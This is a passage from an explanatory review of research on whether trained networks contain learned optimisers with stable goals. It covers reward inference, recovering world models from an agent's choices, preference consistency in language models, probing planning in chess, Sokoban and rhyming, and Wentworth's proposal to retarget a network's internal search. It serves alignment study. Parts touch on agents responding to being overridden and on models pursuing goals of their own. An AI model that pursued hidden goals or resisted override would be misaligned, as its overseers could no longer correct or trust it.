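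Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. Their reasons are that human biases have a lot of detail (an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), that cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and that thousands of years of thought about rationality haven't produced a formula for it. But even if the sensible explanation were equally short, simplicity could not distinguish it from a version with both the planner and the reward function reversed, which takes only a few more bits and produces the same behaviour.

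Simplicity can still provide some evidence about mechanisms. The shortest program that can reach any of 100 goals in the maze from the first section is a search, rather than a table with 9,900 entries. But the program's length doesn't settle whether its goal is to reach the cell it ends up in or to avoid it.

People nevertheless attribute goals to one another and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't have learned these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest. These assumptions are less reliable for a trained network, which may have different kinds of goals from people or make different mistakes.

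### Recovering a world model from choices

The observer's task changes if the agent takes its goal as an instruction, because nobody then has to guess the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which does well enough on sufficiently varied goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can reconstruct this knowledge from the agent's choices. They make the following assumptions:

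- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- An action in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state, and there are at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and it doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in a given order, including goals that offer alternatives ("do this sequence or that one").
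- For each such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An agent with $\delta=0$ is perfect, while one with $\delta=0.9$ may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the observer's estimate. For $n$ greater than 1, the error is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

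If $P$ is 30% and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points for goals of up to 101 steps, and within 0.7 points for goals of up to 10,001 steps. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the estimate is still within about 2 points for goals of up to 10,001 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover because the error can be large relative to $P$. If $P$ is 0.1%, $\delta$ is 0.1 and goals have up to 101 steps, the error could be nearly five times $P$, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about such events.

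The procedure works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Imagine a robot that can pull a lever, which opens a hatch 30% of the time. A researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives:

1. Press the red button, then pull the lever 20 times and have the hatch open at most $r$ times.
2. Press the blue button, then pull the lever 20 times and have the hatch open more than $r$ times.

The robot can't influence the hatch, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative, and the button it presses shows which one it chose. The researcher repeats the question for every $r$ from 0 to 20. The chance of at most five openings is 42%, and the chance of at most six is 61%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue up to $r=5$ and red from $r=6$. It switches at 6 out of 20, so the researcher estimates the probability as 30%. A less reliable robot, with $\delta=0.3$, might already press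 red at $r=5$, and the estimate would then be 25%. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete world model.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals it has to achieve with its next action. The agent must be good at some goals that take several steps, but not all of them, because the proof that the probabilities can be recovered uses only a small set.

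They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumption about success rates. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. That is encouraging, but realistic settings have far more than 20 states.

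### A map doesn't imply a planner

The same idea applies to the maze table that has a move for every combination of cell and goal. We can tell whether there is a wall between two neighbouring cells by looking up the move from one with the other as the goal. If the move goes straight there, there is no wall; otherwise, there is. Checking all 180 borders this way produces a perfect map of the maze. But the table doesn't search, compare routes or contain a map as a separate component.

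The theorem therefore lets an observer recover the world model, but not the optimiser. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also don't prove that the world model is stored in a separate part of the agent. An observer could recover the same world model from a program that searches for its answers and from one that looks them up.

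The result limits how compact a general agent can be. If its choices contain an accurate model of a complicated environment, the agent must hold at least as much information as that model, however short its optimiser is. It can start with less knowledge only if it learns while acting. Richens and colleagues expect some such learning to be necessary wherever nobody can model the environment accurately beforehand. Until the agent has learned enough, it is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks.

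### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their outputs partly at random, as language models usually do, and to agents that see only part of the state of the world, as all robots do.

For agents that choose at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be less than a half. Suppose one alternative has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%. An agent that tosses a coin between them succeeds half the time, which is more than half the best possible rate of 90%. A coin-tosser can always satisfy $\delta=0.5$ on these two-way bets, although its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. When $\delta$ is lower, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough, and this preference reveals the probabilities.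 The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but for a given number of trials the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't choose at random.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. With no time limit, it can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random after its first choice, so it needs to know only which bet is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not have to know the real probabilities at all. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. The theorem therefore supports weaker conclusions about agents with limited senses than it first seems to.

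Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose at random. A researcher could offer the robot a choice between the hatch opening on the next pull and the hatch staying shut for several pulls in a row. A robot that knows the true probability of 30% prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices place the probability between about 28% and 32%.

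### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Some researchers have measured how much a system behaves like a single optimiser, without trying to identify its goal. If a system pursues one objective, its preferences shouldn't form a cycle. For example, if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it should prefer tea to water.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models of different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented the pairs in both orders and combined the answers, so that a model's tendency to pick a particular letter would cancel out.

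If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. Cycles became rarer as the models became more capable, and fell below 1% in the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to summarise each model's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model values it. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. When a model compares outcome 1 with outcome 2, its probability of choosing outcome 1 is $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, with

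$$z=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}.$$ For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an ideal optimiser would. On questions they could answer freely, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

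Mazeika and colleagues conclude from these results that language models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense. The results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but a consistent ranking doesn't require an optimiser. Somebody who used a list of 500 cities' populations to answer which of two cities is larger would never produce a cycle. A model that had learned how people usually rank outcomes could also give consistent answers, without relying on any goal of its own. The researchers also found that larger models have more similar preferences, and suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. That finding fits the idea that the models have learned a common ranking from what people write.

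The free-choice questions come closer to testing whether the preferences guide decisions, but they still elicited statements, not actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because the formula assumes that a model tends to pick what it values more. If a model tended to pick what it values less, the same method would fit its answers equally well and give every utility the wrong sign.

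### Do errors follow a consistent goal?

A system with a single wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether language models do this. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

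$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its error-incoherence is 1. If a model outputs 10 half the time and 18 the other half, its squared bias and variance are both 16, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

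The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they compared probabilities instead of numerical answers but divided the error the same way.

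Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. On the software tasks, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

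A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause incoherence. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long reasoning is at least partly a result of confusion.

Larger models weren't consistently more or less coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

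Hägele and colleagues tested learned optimisers more directly by training networks to imitate an optimiser that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network continue from its own previous steps. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the networks were trained only to copy another optimiser's steps, so they had little practice in recovering from their own mistakes. Rewarding them for reaching the lowest point might have taught them to recover.

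Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks are a weak test of this, because nearly all had a clear right answer and the researchers did not think training had rewarded the models for anything else. There was therefore little reason to expect a consistent wrong goal. They warn that consistent errors, or bias, could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing.

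Inconsistent errors are also compatible with a consistent goal. A student who guesses the answers she doesn't know will get different ones wrong each time, even though she wants to pass on every attempt. Because error-incoherence is a proportion, a model that makes one error in a thousand tries could score close to 1, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to expect incoherence. Only an infinitely small fraction of a complicated system's possible behaviours optimise a fixed objective, so they expect that making a language model act as an optimiser will take considerable effort. This is reasonable for an untrained network, but training doesn't select networks at random. People have produced many programs that play good chess, even though hardly any possible programs do.

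It may also be possible to make models more consistent without changing their goals. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If a model had a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 16, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. Averaging is easy for exam questions, but it can't be applied to actions that have already been taken and can't be undone, such as sending an email.

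### Do the two findings conflict?

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more consistent as models grow, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors on hard tasks do not become more consistent. These findings are compatible because the first study combined many one-letter answers about which outcome is better, and the second measured how much long attempts at the same task differ. Someone can have stable preferences about where to live and still make different mistakes on each tax return. The Qwen3 models also became more coherent with size on easy questions, and the preference study's choices between two short descriptions are not demanding.

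The studies differ more in their predictions about future systems. Mazeika and colleagues think that larger models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions, whereas Hägele and colleagues expect failures that serve no stable goal. A better test would give a model long tasks that affect outcomes it has already ranked, repeat each task many times, and check whether the results tend towards the outcomes it prefers. If they consistently did so despite varying widely, that would suggest the model has a stable goal but pursues it unreliably.

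How consistently a system behaves wouldn't show whether it contains a core optimiser. A search routine with a poor world model could behave erratically, and a collection of heuristics could be perfectly consistent on familiar tasks.

### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which would mean that these measurements cannot reveal a fact about the system itself. They mainly discuss MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises that objective. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random does not.

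Rajcic and Søgaard begin with technical problems. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does as well by wandering at random as by any other method. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by giving a score of zero for objectives the system can't affect. But if every path leads into a black hole, whether the mouse affects the result depends on how the researcher sets up the model. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that researchers could probably fix such problems. They also discuss a method by Everitt and colleagues, who measure what an agent can do and then check how fully it uses those abilities on a task. This avoids confusing an inability to reach a goal with a lack of interest in it.

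Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is difficult to say exactly what a system's goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For any description of a goal, one can add another detail and ask whether the system wants that too. Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when other agents are involved. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits a system, and suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

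*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how AI agents respond to being overridden, argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit. The researcher states which objectives are under consideration, and the measure gives a score relative to each. This is a good reply to the charge that such measures are arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer.

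It only partly answers exactly what the goal is. Experiments can distinguish between some descriptions of the goal, for instance by offering the mouse a different cheese. Similarly, testing an agent that always went to red doors with blue ones can show whether it was looking for doors or for red things. But researchers have to think of the right alternatives first, and two goals that differ only in situations nobody has tested will get the same score.

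*The Veto Variable* also requires only a modest kind of goal-directedness, in which maximising some objective approximates the agent's behaviour well, whether or not the agent represents that objective anywhere. This is enough to predict some of what the agent will do. It is not enough to replace the agent's goal, because an objective that fits the behaviour may not correspond to anything in the network that could be changed.

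*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an attempt to get better evidence of an agent's goal by comparing its behaviour with its beliefs as well as with the facts. For example, a mouse might head for a corner where it wrongly believes there is cheese. Its route looks pointless to an observer who knows the corner is empty, but makes sense given the belief. The paper also lists assumptions under which behaviour alone could identify a goal in principle: the observer sees everything, the agent maximises its utility perfectly and copes equally well with new environments, and the observer can design those environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the researchers also looked for representations of the goal inside the network.

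## Do trained networks contain search processes?

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network searches, but researchers can also inspect its *activations*, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input. Later layers use these numbers in their own calculations. The activations change from one input to the next but the parameters don't, so if a network makes a plan, the plan must be somewhere in its activations.

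The best evidence of learned search comes from networks that play games, because researchers can work out what a good plan would be and then look for it in the network. There is less evidence from language models, and it is harder to interpret.

### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network represents its move after next, a researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, records the activations, and trains a probe to predict that move from them. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain information about the move. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the move itself instead of reading it from the activations. As a check, researchers often train the same kind of probe on the activations of a network with random parameters,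 or on the raw board, and measure how much worse it does.

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They may set an activation to zero (*ablation*), replace it with its value from a different input (*activation patching*), or add a vector that pushes the network's behaviour in a chosen direction (*steering*). The activations that represent a future move help produce the network's current move if disturbing them changes that choice, while disturbing other activations has little effect.

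### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that works much like AlphaZero, with a neural network guiding a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to find out whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it gives a probability for each legal move in a position after a single pass through its layers. Without the search, it has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

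A network could play well just by recognising patterns, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once. To find positions where patterns were unlikely to be enough, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller version did not.

In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should contain some information about the rook move before it moves the knight.

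Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this easy to test. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and swapped in the activations of one square from the changed version. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the player's next move after this one would land had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Swapping the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

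The researchers also found part of the route by which this information travels. Leela has 360 *attention heads*, components that pass information from one square to another. One of them often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%, even though it changed only one of about 1.5 million numbers. Cutting all of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

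Other heads match the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In positions where the later move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. Leela then usually gave the right move a much lower probability, while blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way made little difference. A probe trained on Leela identified the later move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

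These results show that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it also compares several lines of play, which search requires. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if it compares the two lines.

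Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. The head that relays information from the third move often does the same for the fifth and seventh, so Leela seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. However, this head matters most when checkmate is near, and another head matters more in other positions. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

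Leela's look-ahead is therefore neither very compact nor very general. It works in many kinds of chess position, but it relies on different heads for different kinds of position, and a head that links squares a knight's move apart would be useless outside chess. These experiments also didn't look for a representation of the objective, and a network could learn to favour moves that lead to checkmate without representing winning as a goal.

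### Right answers that Leela discards

Even when look-ahead finds the best move, Leela may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as though the network ended there, and played the resulting versions against one another. The rating was 351 with no layers, 1,670 just before the last layer and 2,268 with all layers.

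Later layers generally improve Leela's play, but they also discard many correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues used Jenner and colleagues' rules for selecting difficult puzzles and found 23,601 that Leela solved and 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the right line would have ended in checkmate.

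The look-ahead was working in these puzzles. The square of the later move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose.

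Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela plays too cautiously. Its early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while its later layers put increasing weight on protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test this, they steered the activations just before the last layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved.

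This is good evidence that caution causes many of the errors. But sacrifices work much more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so almost any push towards bolder play might help. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than restore answers that earlier layers had found.

Training would have rewarded the right moves in the forgotten puzzles, not the cautious ones, if these positions had come up. Leela's network learns to match the results of the program's search, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93% of it went to the right move. The network probably chooses cautious moves wrongly here because caution helps in ordinary games.

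The look-ahead and the caution are separate enough that one intervention can weaken the caution and let Leela play the move the look-ahead found. But the look-ahead alone does not determine Leela's move. Someone who could read its answer would still have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. If a more capable system contained a core optimiser, the system's other tendencies might override that optimiser in the same way.

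### How a Sokoban network makes a plan

Researchers have a more complete account of a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next. Its designers rewarded it for solving puzzles but didn't give it a search routine or a model of the game.

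Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions form routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start of a puzzle, the arrows became more accurate, as expected if the network was still searching.

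To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The network normally takes the short path. They changed its activations to mark the short path as one the player would never use and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the network took the long path and solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time, compared with 28% for random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box in the same way worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4% for random changes. These interventions changed the route to the goal, and it would be a harder test to give a network a different goal.

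Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the planning method from the parameters. The network's main activations form 96 grids, called *channels*, with the same layout as the board. Of these, 59 hold parts of the plan. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box right from that square. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier moves cut the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

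The network builds and revises a plan as follows:

1. It starts short pieces of path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Going straight on gets more weight than turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the channels, which stop the path from running through them.
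4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative values spread back along it and weaken it, so that a different branch can grow.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.
6. Other channels work out how the player must walk to carry out the pushes, and pick the direction for the player's current square. That becomes the next move.

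In one puzzle, a path growing backwards from a target reached a junction, continued straight up, turned and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, the other branch took over, and the path joined one coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network no longer backtracked. Its plan ran through the wall, and it failed to find the real route.

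The network can also plan two pushes in different directions from the same square if they happen at different times. It stores the later push in a separate long-term channel, where it doesn't compete with the earlier one. After the player makes the first push, the second moves into the short-term channel.

The researchers argue that the network is a learned optimiser in the 2019 sense. The evidence for search is convincing, since the network generates possible routes, rejects those that don't work and picks one. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, as that definition requires. Some channels mark the targets, and Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path to an estimate of its value. But training penalised every step the player took, so a path's value should depend on its length, which its strength doesn't reflect. The network usually picks short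 routes because they join up first.

They showed this by giving the network two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, that each needed only two more squares. It chose the longer route. The preference for short routes is thus a by-product of how the search runs. The network has no stored preference to edit, so changing which routes it prefers would mean changing the search.

The planning method is compact. The network extends paths mostly by reusing the same small patterns of weights on every square. Four other networks that started training from different random parameters learned the same kind of structure. Much of this structure appeared early, and the mechanism by which directions suppress one another was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Training evidently reached this search in small steps, perhaps because even a short piece of path next to a target helps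 the player choose a move.

The method also works on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. The last part of the network accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small substitute to test larger ones. The network solved a 20-by-20 version of the puzzle with the dead end but failed at 30 by 30, because the plan faded as it got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve versions up to 40 by 40.

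But the search would not work in a different game. In the maze program from the first section, the map was separate from the code that searched it. The Sokoban network also takes the position of the walls as an input, but the rules of movement are in the weights that do the searching. For example, the weights that extend a path to the right also encode that a push to the right moves a box one square. If boxes slid until they hit something, those weights would produce impossible routes. The network's search and this part of its world model are the same component, so nobody could move one to a new problem without the other.

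The network's design also makes this kind of plan easy to learn, because it applies the same weights to every square several times per move. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of a different design, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the Sokoban network decides when to switch from one box to another.

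### Do language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

A language model shown the English words "sea" and "bread" with their French translations, followed by "dog", will probably reply "chien". Picking up a task from examples in this way, without any change to the model's parameters, is called *in-context learning*. One explanation is that the model runs a small optimiser in its activations.

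Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, developed this explanation using regression, the problem of fitting a formula to examples. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the network has to predict the $y$ that goes with a new number $x$. It could assume that $y=wx$, start with $w=0$ and improve $w$ by gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. After one step of size $\eta$, the prediction is

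$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

A simple attention head can calculate this sum. It multiplies each example's input by the new input ($x_i x$), multiplies the result by the example's output ($y_i$), and adds everything up. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.1, one step predicts $0.1\times(2\times3+4\times6)=3$. The correct answer is 6, since each output is twice its input. A second step gives 4.5 and a third 5.25, so a network with more layers can get closer by taking more steps.

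Networks trained on such problems seem to learn something like this. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a finding by von Oswald and colleagues that these networks approximate gradient descent and can learn more advanced versions of it. It also describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that a simplified transformer with the best possible settings carries out one step of a refined form of gradient descent.

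This optimiser is very compact and works without facts about what the numbers stand for. But it chooses only the value of $w$, and its objective is to fit the examples. It doesn't predict the results of actions or make plans, so Taufeeque and colleagues accept that it optimises something but do not count it as the behaviour of an agent.

It is also doubtful that ordinary language models work this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that the claims are too strong for real models, which learn from large amounts of text rather than regression problems. One of its arguments is that language models' answers can change with the order of the examples, whereas the sum above is the same in any order. This is stronger evidence against gradient descent that uses all the examples at once than against a version that uses them one at a time, which would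 also be sensitive to order.

The model in the translation example already knew French, so the two translated words may only have told it which task to do. *Learning without training* (2025) calls it a central question whether in-context learning is really learning or just selects something the model can already do. The paper also notes that most work connecting gradient descent with standard transformers used prompts of input-output pairs, which are unlike most of what people type into a chatbot.

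### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse is a useful test of planning in language models because a rhyming line is easier to write with its last word in mind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied couplets by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

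*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two parts of this process. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation of the word it is aiming for. In *backward planning*, it uses this representation to choose the words that come before it. This planning can also occur in ordinary prose, where a model that is going to write "elephant" must first write "an" instead of "a". The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

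A model can rhyme without planning. When it reaches the end of the second line, it can look back at the end of the first and find a word that fits. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching to test whether Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models plan their rhymes. At the end of the first line, probes could read information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But changing the activations at that point had almost no effect on the rhyme, except in Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied on the rhyming word in the first line.

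This is an example of the barometer problem, since most of the models contained information about the rhyme at a point where they didn't use it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of planning. The result need not contradict the evidence from the 23 models, because Ma and Rui tested one kind of plan in one place, and a model could prepare for a rhyme in some other way.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer of rhyme information to the end of the line. This mechanism is compact, but it only passes on information about a sound. The rest of the network has to supply the words that have that sound and build a sensible sentence around one of them. Tests on rhyming couplets can't show whether the same heads would help the model plan a proof or a business.

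### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found, in Sandmann and colleagues' summary, that networks can solve arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. If training tended to find compact general methods, we might expect a language model that can add to have learned one, since long addition is a short procedure that works for numbers of any size.

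For example, given 47 + 36, one rule might use the rough size of the two numbers to favour answers in the eighties. Another might use their last digits, 7 and 6, to favour answers that end in 3. Only 83 satisfies both, although neither rule adds the numbers. With enough rules of this kind, a network could solve most addition problems with numbers as long as those in its training data and still fail on longer ones.

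Nikankin and colleagues' result is evidence against inferring a shared mechanism from shared lessons, even in arithmetic, where a short mechanism certainly exists. The evidence is limited because a network that must answer in a single pass has little capacity to carry digits from column to column. A model that can write out its working can follow the school method one digit at a time.

A language model can also search in its written reasoning, rather than within its layers, by proposing an approach, finding a mistake and trying something else. Bush and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Such a process can generate, evaluate and choose among options in almost any subject, so it is much more general than the search in the Sokoban network. But the same network generates and evaluates the options, using everything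 it has learned, so doing each step well may depend on billions of parameters even though the overall procedure can be described in a sentence.

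## Can a learned optimiser be given a new goal?

When Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban network's plan, the network took a different route to the same targets. To give it a new goal, they would have had to find and change whatever makes it aim for those targets. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed aligning AI systems this way. Experiments on small networks have since had partial success, but none has shown that a general search can be given an arbitrary goal.

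### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth noticed that many complicated alignment schemes would work better if researchers had excellent tools for interpreting networks. With such tools, he argued, they could skip the schemes and do three things:

1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the general-purpose search inside the system.
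3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

Giving the maze program from the first section a new goal would mean changing one variable. A trained network has no labelled variables, so the plan depends on two assumptions about what training produces.

According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the world is structured so that humans and AI systems will both find certain concepts, such as "tree", useful for summarising it. If so, a capable system may already have a concept close to what people mean by "what the user intends".

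The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search, which Wentworth defines as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. He expects this because search is recursive. Someone planning a trip to Oslo has to work out how to reach the airport, and then how to get a taxi at five in the morning. A search that takes goals as inputs can call itself on each of these smaller problems, while one with a single built-in goal cannot. Since training favours compact solutions, Wentworth thinks it will favour a search that can be reused in this way.

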